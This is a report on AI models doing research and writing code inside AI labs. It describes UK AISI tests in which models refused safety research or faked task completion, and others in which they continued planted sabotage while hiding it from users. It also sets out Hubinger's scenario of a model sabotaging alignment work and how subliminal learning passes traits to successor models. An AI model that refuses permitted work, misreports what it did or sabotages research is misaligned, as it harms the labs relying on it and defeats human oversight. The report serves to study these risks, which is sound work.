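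Researchers could easily underestimate what today's models can do. A researcher who last tried a model on theory a year ago may not try again, and the lab then neglects a project that would now take little work.

### Models that refuse safety research

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has twice run simulations in which a model does research inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round, which tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

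Each model received the instructions and tools of a coding assistant at work inside Anthropic. Sonnet 4.5 played the user and invented what the tools returned. The researchers varied four things:

- the purpose of the research, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves, or better at mathematics
- the activity, such as generating training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor
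- whether the research would alter the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the model worked with a user or alone

The model had a chance to sabotage each task. A grading model flagged a few possible cases, but every case that people checked was a false alarm.

The researchers did find that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did so much less often. Sometimes the models objected to the goal of the research, saying, for example, that self-preservation can be valid or that a model should be free to report wrongdoing. In other cases they objected to taking part in their own training, or said people should approve changes to models already in use.

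The purpose of the research affected refusals much more than which model it concerned. Refusals were about as common when the research concerned a different model, so self-preservation doesn't explain them well. In a lab that relied on these models, research on self-preservation would have gone more slowly than research on mathematics, whatever priority the lab gave to each.

The simulation exaggerated the problem somewhat. The model playing the user had instructions to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes made harmless tasks sound worse. For example, it turned a mathematics task into one about training models to do pupils' homework. But Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice to help with UK AISI's real research. In one case, a researcher wanted to edit records so that models would mistake a test for real use. Sonnet 4.5 agreed after the researcher wrote a page explaining why the work was important,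 but Opus 4.5 still refused.

### Poor work that looks like a dead end

Staff can see when a model refuses a task, and they can rewrite the request or use another model. They have a harder time noticing when a model has not really tried. When working alone, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often marked a task as finished without attempting it, though both sometimes did the work after a few automatic reminders.

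Less obvious neglect could lead a team to drop a good idea. Suppose a method for detecting deception works only with the right settings, and each attempt has a 10% chance of finding them. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 65% with ten attempts, but only 27% with three. A model that stops after three will usually report, truthfully, that it could not get the method to work, and the team may then abandon the method.

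The model might stop early because it is sandbagging, because training has rewarded it for finishing quickly, or because it is worse at this kind of problem. Staff get the same negative result in each case. They could have a second model retry a sample of the failed problems, though that model may share the first one's weaknesses.

### Carrying on with sabotage

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers 297 scenarios and four Claude models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Refusals had almost disappeared by this second round of tests, and the two newest models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, refused almost nothing. Kirk, Souly and colleagues also found that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task.

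Again, no model sabotaged research of its own accord. If the 297 scenarios were a random sample of real lab work, and each model did each one once, this result would still be compatible with a model sabotaging up to about 1% of its tasks. A lab may give a model thousands of tasks, so even a rate that low could mean many sabotaged ones.

UK AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. A separate model wrote realistic records of an assistant starting to undermine a safety project. The researchers cut each record off partway and gave it to the tested model as its own history. The tested model could then expose and fix the problem, or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

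Mythos Preview also tended to hide what it was doing. In 65% of the cases where the earlier record contained reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on, it reasoned privately about sabotage but presented the work to the user as harmless. The rate for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5% to 8%. UK AISI does not know why Mythos Preview differs so much from them.

This is the clearest evidence here of deliberate misreporting, but it comes from a situation the researchers created. Something similar could arise in a lab if one model took over another's unfinished work. We can infer much less from it about a model that starts a project from scratch.

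Opus 4.7's perfect score should also be treated with some caution, because Kirk and colleagues found that the model raised the possibility that it was being tested notably often. They also found that all four models could reliably tell the simulations from real use when asked. Souly and colleagues had already warned that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of getting away with it, or in situations their scenarios didn't cover.

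### Hubinger's argument about alignment research

In *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, an essay giving his personal views, Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger explains why such sabotage by models roughly as capable as people could matter so much. He doesn't expect most of the danger of an AI takeover to come directly from these models. But if a much more capable model did take over, he thinks the decisive mistake would probably have come earlier, around the time AIs started doing most alignment research in place of people.

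In his example, it happens like this:

1. Training a model for long research projects gives it an unwanted goal, and it wants later models to keep that goal.
2. The lab has the model run experiments on its own alignment, with a person approving each action.
3. The model mislabels the parts of its network involved in deception, writes tests that it will later recognise, and adds bugs that make the results look better than they are.
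4. Staff find some of the bugs and take them for ordinary mistakes. The model also plants suspicious-looking but harmless code, so that they get used to false alarms.
5. The lab fails to find the goal, and later models inherit it.

To succeed, the model would have to plan well, understand its situation, avoid suspicion and stick to the plan across many separate sessions.

Some of this is already plausible. UK AISI reports that AI companies increasingly use models for safety research, and its tests show that models can recognise their situation. Mythos Preview's misleading reports suggest that it has some ability to avoid suspicion.

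The unwanted goal is the weakest part of the case, since no model in either evaluation began sabotage unprompted. There is also little evidence of the consistency that Hubinger's example requires, in which the lab has several copies of the model check the same work and all of them have to cooperate. If each copy continued sabotage 7% of the time, independently of the others, three copies would all do so about once in 2,900 attempts. Copies of the same model are not independent, so they could all continue much more often than that, but Mythos Preview was still far from following a shared plan. The models seldom realised that someone else had written their history, so that realisation can't explain why they so rarely continued the sabotage.

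Readers of the essay raised other objections. One thought a lab was more likely to catch a clumsy early attempt than to miss a perfect one. Another doubted that a model could tell its own work from a decoy researchers had made to test its honesty. Hubinger proposed that a lab with a model capable of such sabotage should stop using it for everyday or autonomous work until the lab could show that this was safe. A commenter called those limits "wildly unaffordable", but others replied that this was not true of asking for the evidence first.

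The evidence so far doesn't support the claim that current models are secretly undermining safety research. Hubinger's point about timing is more convincing and doesn't depend on sabotage. If a lab gets its ideas, rankings and negative results from one model, that model's blind spots can leave the lab too confident in a safety method, which it may then use on the next model.

No public study shows a model steering a real lab's research agenda, deliberately or by accident. The experiments on ideas took place outside the big labs, UK AISI's study used a simulated company, and Anthropic counted the extra work its staff did but didn't say which lines of research gained or lost. A lab could find out more by recording who proposed each project, how the model ranked it, which tasks the model refused, and how low-ranked ideas turned out when somebody tried them anyway. METR wants to repeat its survey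 inside major AI companies and could ask which projects staff have dropped since they started working with AI.

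## How a model's code becomes part of the lab's systems

A research idea changes a lab only if someone believes in it enough to act on it, but code that engineers have merged keeps running even if everyone forgets it is there. Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, and Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, the code that runs live products and systems.

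### From request to running code

Suppose an engineer wants to speed up the program that removes duplicate documents from a lab's training data. With a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run programs, the change goes through six steps:

1. The engineer asks for a faster program, perhaps in a sentence or two.
2. The model reads the existing code, edits several files and produces a draft, often with tests of its own.
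3. The lab's computers run automated tests, which check that the program still gives the right results on known examples.
4. A person, another model or both read the changed lines and ask for corrections.
5. The engineer merges the change.
6. Other programs start to rely on it, and the next training run uses whatever documents it lets through.

In the second step, the model has to decide how similar two documents must be to count as duplicates, which the engineer never specified. Suppose its draft compares only the first thousand characters of each document because that is much faster. The tests pass because every test document has a different opening. But in the real data, a few thousand accident reports begin with the same standard page, so the program keeps one and discards the rest. A reviewer will catch this if they ask about the thousand-character limit, but will approve the code if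 they check only that it is tidy and passes the tests.

The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handles its own changes in much the same order. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes several layers of automated checks, AI review, and human approval that depends on how risky the change is. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

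### Why merged code keeps acting

Once merged, a program runs without the model that wrote it. If the lab switched that model off tomorrow, the duplicate filter would still drop accident reports. Engineers can revert a change (restore the earlier version), but this gets harder as they build other things that depend on it. Reverting also doesn't undo past effects. A model already trained on the filtered data, for example, stays the same unless the lab retrains it.

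Mistakes matter most in code that shapes later models or the evidence about them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, call such work "privileged tasks", and include generating training data, running evaluations and maintaining core infrastructure. Anthropic has had recent faults in several of these areas. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises some that the company disclosed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August:

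- In training, the written-out reasoning of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 leaked into the calculation of their rewards in at least 2.7% of episodes. Developers try to prevent this, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that hides what it is doing. In a million episodes, 2.7% is 27,000. Anthropic aims to get the rate below 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million.
- In data handling, a bug taught Mythos 5 some bad behaviours that Anthropic had wanted it only to flag. The company caught and fixed this during training.
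- In security, models ran without the required safeguards against biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the scale in its title. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse.

Evaluation code can fail just as quietly, as happened with the faulty default setting in Opus 4.6's tests. Benzinga doesn't say whether people or models wrote the code behind the August faults, but either way those faults are a fair guide to what a bad change in these places can do.

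A harmful change can also be tiny. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days. Staff noticed the problem quickly because jobs were crashing. The duplicate filter doesn't crash anything, so nobody would have a reason to look for a fault in it.

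### How much of the code AI writes

Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that the company merged. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that models were writing 90% of the code on many of its teams, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated a company-wide average of about 50%. The share has since risen a good deal, but the figures quoted still vary widely. The lowest, from Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, measures the share of AI R&D work that Claude "leads", not the share of code it writes.

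| Anthropic's figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% (May 2026) | Lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude | Scripts and experimental code, and any lines by Claude that the tracing missed |
| 90% or more (leadership's estimate) | All code, including scripts and experiments | How much of it reaches production |
| "Large majority" (August 2026) | Code merged into production | An exact percentage |
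| About 90% (October 2026) | The code of one product, Claude Code | The rest of the company's code |
| 26% (September 2026) | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" | Work to which Claude contributes without leading it |

The August figure dates from July 15 or earlier, because the risk report covers events only up to that date, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The 80% figure probably understates how much Claude has replaced typing code by hand, because the remaining lines include files that other programs generated.

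The total amount of code has grown along with Claude's share of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day would now merge 800, at least 640 of them written by Claude. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if a line of code is as good as it was before 2025 and the code is no more verbose, the rise would still mean that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with him.

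A line count also doesn't show which lines matter. A thousand lines of sample data count a thousand times as much as the one setting that crashed the training jobs. None of these figures measures how much of the code a person read before merging it, which would be more useful for judging the risk.

The figures don't separate released models from unreleased ones either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic uses both Mythos 5 and the internal-only Model 2 "heavily" for coding, other agentic work and generating data. The Next Web adds that Model 2 has not been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release. Some of its code has presumably reached production anyway, so the review of each change matters a lot. Anthropic lists such reviews among its "blocking interventions", alongside sandboxing and the protection of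 model weights.

### How well reviewers catch faults

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it can merge. Anthropic's best published evidence on AI reviewers comes from running this tool on old changes, where it caught about a third of the bugs that had later caused incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Some of the company's best engineers had written these bugs, and nobody had caught them in time, so a third is a useful gain.

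The test is less informative about current practice. It covered code written by people, but Claude now writes most of the code the tool reviews, and a Claude reviewer may miss the kinds of mistakes that a Claude author makes. The test also covered only bugs that led to a visible incident. Anthropic does not report a false alarm rate, and engineers who see many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

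The Claude Code team has gone further in replacing human attention. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that once the team had thorough reviews of most changes, it began looking for the minimum human review time "that doesn't raise reverts or incidents." This is a sensible target for a product with many users, who complain when something breaks, but it would work badly for training data or safety tests. The duplicate filter would cause no incident and nobody would revert it, so the lab could keep cutting review time without this measure showing any harm.

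The team's motto, "You land it, you own it", makes whoever merges a change responsible for it, though the team also says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code. That was true of most large programs long before AI, but each part used to have an author who had understood it at least when writing it, and a colleague could ask that person why the filter stops at a thousand characters.

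It is harder to tell whether reviewers trust AI-written code too readily, and the evidence is mostly indirect. The programming students in Wen's study approved many faulty programs even though they could run them, and Anthropic has admitted that busy teams may merge changes they don't fully understand. In one case in the August risk report, Claude agents declined to do parts of a task, and the people overseeing them found out only from a manual review three days later.

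Anthropic's success figures may overstate Claude's improvement for the same reason. Its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less and less often, and in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 points in six months. Another Claude model judges the sessions, and counts one as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Much of the improvement must be real, but the success rate would also rise if staff stopped reading closely and so made fewer corrections.

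Employees have good reason to read their agents' work less closely. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees have started building tools to help them keep track. One employee, quoted in *When AI builds itself*, described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

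### What a maintainer would accept

A careful engineer may still send back code that passes its tests. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It measures whether a project's maintainer, the person who decides what goes into it, would merge a model's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers. These cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions.

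Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, sets larger tasks and stricter standards. More than 20 experienced open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task. The requests are deliberately incomplete, as real ones tend to be. For example, a request might mention a bug in one part of a program when a similar part nearby has the same bug, and a thorough engineer would fix both.

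| Model | Score on FrontierCode 2.0 | Points below its score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Two weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

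A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and the rest get a mark for how many of the other criteria they meet. Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% is therefore not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. If every task counts equally, it could have scored zero on half of them and averaged 91% on the others, or scored zero on 30% and averaged 65% on the others. The share of its changes that met the essential criteria could be anywhere from 45.5% to 100%.

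The benchmark is also stricter than everyday practice. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and its checks often found subtle cases that the original solutions had missed. One automated check found a security hole in a project's existing code. Plenty of human work that maintainers accepted would presumably lose marks too. The benchmark also grades what the model produces on its own, whereas an engineer at a lab can send a draft back with comments.

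Even so, the results give reviewers an idea of where to look. Cognition finds that models struggle to infer what the user wants, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term effects of a change. These faults are hard to spot because reviewers see the lines the model changed, but not the others it should have changed.

### How many faults get through

A short calculation shows how much depends on the amount of code and the quality of review. Suppose a lab merges 10,000 changes a week if nobody objects, 0.1% of them have a serious accidental fault, and review catches 90% of those. The number that gets through is

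faults missed = changes × share with a fault × (1 − share caught)

which comes to 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1, or one a week. If the number of changes grew eightfold, as the amount of code per engineer has at Anthropic, or if review got worse, the result would be:

| Changes a week | Serious faults | Share caught | Faults missed each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 80% | 2 |
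| 80,000 | 80 | 90% | 8 |
| 80,000 | 80 | 80% | 16 |

The last row shows the most realistic result of growth, because more code tends to make review worse. Reviewers with 1,000 hours a week between them can spend six minutes on each of 10,000 changes, but only 45 seconds on each of 80,000. Even if review stayed as good as before, the models would have to make serious mistakes one-eighth as often to keep missed faults at one a week.

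Faults also accumulate. If each one goes unnoticed for six months, a lab that misses one a week has about 26 in its systems at any time, and a lab that misses 16 a week has more than 400.

An AI reviewer helps less than it seems to if people review less carefully because of it. Suppose it catches a third of the faults that people miss, in line with Anthropic's look at past incidents. If people still catch 90% of faults, the number that get through falls from one a week to 0.67. If people come to rely on the tool and catch only 80%, they miss two a week, the tool catches a third of those, and 1.33 get through, which is more than before the lab had the tool. The break-even point is a human catch rate of 85%. This assumes that the tool does no better on the faults people have newly begun to miss, but it may, since some of those will be easy to catch.

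The lab can also divide its reviewers' time unevenly, as Anthropic does when it ties human approval to risk. If 500 of the 10,000 changes affect training, evaluation, security or data handling, reviewers could give those an hour each and still have about three minutes for each of the others. This is better than six minutes for every change, as long as somebody sorts the changes correctly. The change to the duplicate filter began as a request for more speed, so a hurried engineer or a model might well have labeled it low risk.

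All these rates are invented. A lab most needs to know the share of faults that review catches, which it could measure by planting harmless faults in proposed changes and counting how many its reviewers find. If it told some reviewers that a person wrote the change and others that a model did, it would also learn whether they trust the model too much.

### Accidents, design choices and sabotage

The calculation covers honest mistakes, which are well documented in FrontierCode and in any lab's own incident records. The evidence is nearly as strong for unannounced design choices, such as the thousand-character rule, because Cognition's maintainers mark models down for ignoring a project's conventions or failing to reuse existing code. One such choice rarely matters much, but a model that drafts most of the changes will tend to make the same choice each time, and a lab could end up with a consistent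 way of handling data or errors that nobody discussed.

Charnock and colleagues list deliberate sabotage among the possible risks, since a misaligned or compromised model working inside a lab could put exploitable weaknesses into code or corrupt a later model's training data. The evidence comes mostly from tests in which researchers set up the sabotage themselves, such as Anthropic's in 2024, and no model in UK AISI's simulations began sabotage unprompted.

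A catch rate measured on ordinary bugs probably overstates how often reviewers would catch sabotage, because a model that meant to do damage could take account of what reviewers tend to check. Monitoring provides a second but imperfect defence. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses.

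Good review of the most important code helps against all of these problems, but outsiders currently know little about how much review takes place. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what proportion of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, and what methods the experts use. They suggest that developers give the sensitive details to trusted third parties, so that developers can publish a summary figure without revealing how the training works.

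## How a model helps to build its successor

Engineers can revert merged code, but a fault introduced during a model's training is much harder to remove because it is spread across billions of weights. A confined model's effects on a successor (a later model it helps to design, train or test) are therefore among the most lasting it can have. Such help is already routine. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it uses existing Claude models to help develop future generations.

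An existing model can write or select its successor's training data, score the successor's answers, design experiments and improve the software that runs the training. The model's own faults are most likely to pass to the successor through the data and scores, since these directly determine what the successor learns to do.

### Writing, selecting and scoring what the successor learns from

Labs have models write training material partly because a successor can learn to outperform the model that wrote it. Suppose a model solves a type of hard problem only once in ten tries. If the lab gives it 20 independent tries at each problem and keeps only the solutions that pass an automatic check, the lab will have a correct solution to about 88% of the problems. It can then train the successor on those solutions and leave out the roughly 90% of attempts that failed.

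The check removes wrong answers but keeps any habits that appear in correct ones. If the older model protects passwords with an outdated method in 2% of its programs, a million programs will contain 20,000 examples of it, and all of them may pass the check. A reviewer who reads 500 programs at random will see about ten examples and may take each for a small slip. Facts, mistakes, tone and a tendency to refuse certain requests can all reach the successor this way.

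A model can also shape its successor by filtering the training data, even if it writes none of that data itself. When Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, it said that it had used Llama 2 to produce training examples for the programs that selected good text. Suppose such a filter sorts a million documents, of which 10,000 describe ways in which AI systems have failed. It keeps 90% of the other documents but only 45% of these, perhaps because accident reports are badly formatted. Their share of the training data then falls from 1% to about 0.5%. Someone who inspected the finished data would find nothing wrong with it, because every remaining document is genuine.

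Scoring comes later, during reinforcement learning. Human raters used to make most of the judgements, but a model can make them too. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), a model compared pairs of answers against a written list of principles, and the reward model was trained on its choices.

A small bias does more damage here than in a test. Reward training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. For any two possible answers to the same question, the ideal outcome of such training is

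new odds = old odds × e^(difference in score ÷ β)

where β sets how strong the penalty is. Take two answers that are equally correct and, before training, equally likely. If the scoring model gives the more confident one 0.2 points extra and β is 0.1, the odds go from 1 to about 7.4, and the successor gives the confident answer 88% of the time. If β is 0.05, it does so 98% of the time. A 0.2-point bias in a test affects only close comparisons, but training is full of close comparisons, because the same model writes all the answers.

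### Traits that pass through unrelated numbers

In all these cases, a careful enough person could in principle find the fault by studying the data or the scores. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case where reading the data doesn't help. In what they called subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of the teacher model that wrote its training data, even though the data has no visible connection to the trait.

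The basic experiment works like this:

1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal, such as owls.
2. They have the teacher continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and punctuation.
4. They train the student, a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student in various ways for its favourite animal.

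The original model chose the owl 12% of the time and the student more than 60% of the time. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. Some students gave more than a one-word answer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a later paper on the same effect, quotes the answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" from a student whose teacher had been told to be obsessed with cats.

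Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. They also tested a teacher that earlier training had made misaligned. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output, but students trained on the rest still sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, which students of normal teachers almost never did.

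A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose its fondness for owls equals a, and the number it writes equals a + b. The teacher and student both start with both weights at 0. Raising the teacher's a to 1 makes it fond of owls and also makes it write 1 instead of 0. The student is then trained to write 1 as well. Training adjusts both of its weights equally, because both contribute equally to the number, and each ends at 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's fondness for owls, although it was trained only on the number 1.

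If the student is instead built so that the number it writes equals *b* + *c* and *a* affects only owls, it can learn to write 1 without changing *a*. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, a small step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any material, never moves the student away from the change that training made in the teacher. The proof does not cover students that start from different weights.

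The experiments support this. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models (models before a lab's later training). It also disappeared when the researchers put the number lists in the student's prompt instead of training on them, which suggests that the lists contain no hidden message that any model could read. In a test with very small networks, a student learned to recognise more than half of handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's irrelevant outputs on images of pure noise, but only if both networks had started from the same weights.

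Later work has made the effect look more fragile. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in a small Gemma model and traced it to a few places in the data where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, the method used to train the students. LoRA saves computing resources by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, it might train 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. If LoRA is responsible, the effect is less of a risk for a lab that trains all of a successor's weights.

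It would be reassuring if the effect occurred only with LoRA, but this isn't settled. The effect was most reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't reveal how its service trains them, so the LoRA paper concentrates on models with public weights. The digit experiment didn't use LoRA. It seems likely that LoRA makes the effect much stronger in large models but isn't the only possible cause.

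A successor with a new base model is probably safe from this particular effect, but one built on the same base as the model that writes its data may not be. Labs do reuse base models. OpenAI, for example, plans to reuse the one from the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The simplest precaution is to have a model with a different base write the data, though that model will have habits of its own.

A lab also cannot rely on screening the data, because studies by Balcells Obeso and colleagues in October 2026 and Clarke and colleagues in November found that training data can pass safety checks and still cause misalignment.

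### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

A model can also help build its successor by improving training software. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the clearest measured case, in which a system built on Gemini models made Gemini's training faster.

AlphaEvolve searches for better programs by trial and selection. People give it a working program and a second program that scores any proposed replacement. The system prompts Gemini models with some earlier attempts, and they suggest changes. The smaller model, Gemini Flash, produces many ideas, and the larger Gemini Pro produces fewer but better ones. The system runs and scores each new program, stores it in a database, then selects programs from the database for the next prompt.

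Training a language model consists largely of multiplying very large tables of numbers. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split one of these multiplications into smaller pieces, which made it 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The operation must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time. The proportional saving in staff time was larger, because this kind of work had taken experts weeks and now took days of automated experiments.

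AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google had already been using the rule for more than a year when it announced AlphaEvolve. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company had deployed AlphaEvolve's algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure.

This is a feedback loop, but a 1% saving doesn't make each generation much faster than the last. It also carries little risk of passing on a model's character, because a correct new multiplication program gives the same results as the old one. The successor learns what it would have learned anyway, only sooner. The main danger is a program that is fast but slightly wrong. People can guard against that by comparing the two programs' results, which is much easier than judging a million written answers.

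Experiment design falls somewhere between software and data. When a model proposes a training method such as PowerCool, the successor inherits a choice that people might not have made, though they can measure whether the method works. A model that designs safety tests or monitors for its successor can pass on its blind spots, because the lab may never look for a fault that those tests and monitors don't cover.

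Google has already used AlphaEvolve for safety work of this sort. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers used it to improve a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and flags unwanted use. AlphaEvolve started from a simple script and produced designs similar to one the researchers had also used. The paper recommends such systems for safety problems that reduce to improving one or more numbers.

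People still designed the set-up, ran a small search, investigated why the probes did worse on fresh data than the scores AlphaEvolve was improving had indicated, and then ran a larger search. If they had trusted those scores, they would have given Gemini a weaker monitor than they realized.

### How fast AI research is speeding up

Estimates of how far models can take over AI research depend a good deal on the kind of work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's November results, which centre on the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the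 best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason may be that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

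The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a tenfold increase from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for them than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

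Figures from inside the companies are more modest. OpenAI says that when staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents finish 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is close to the 50% success rate METR uses for its horizon, but METR's horizon is 27 hours, about ten times as long as these tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success and finds that those extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

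The gap probably exists because METR's tasks are clearly described and can be checked, while a researcher's real request is often vague and depends on work elsewhere in the company. Errors in measuring how long people take can't explain a gap that large. Horizons on real requests could still grow quickly from a lower starting point, but Naam finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

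In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the company's internal index of model capability had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

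In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reports. This doesn't flatly contradict the October report. Google released stronger models between the report and the interview, and AI can contribute a great deal to a model without speeding up progress if each step also gets harder. But the October report deserves more weight until Google publishes newer figures, because it rested on measurements rather than one executive's judgement.

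The speedup may also differ between labs. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

A loop that is weak today could become strong once models do nearly all the research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on September 28, 2026, describes this possibility. Alan Chan led the paper, and his co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress within months or less.

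One argument starts from the shortage of researchers. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI, and training another researcher takes years. A lab with a model as good as those people could run many copies at once, adding the equivalent of millions of researchers. The copies would build a better model, and all of them could switch to it before starting on the next one.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists describe this with a number r, the returns to research effort. In the simplest version, r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done doubles. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. After one doubling of total research, the next requires twice as much work, but there are 2^r times as many researchers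 to do it. So

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2 ÷ 2^r

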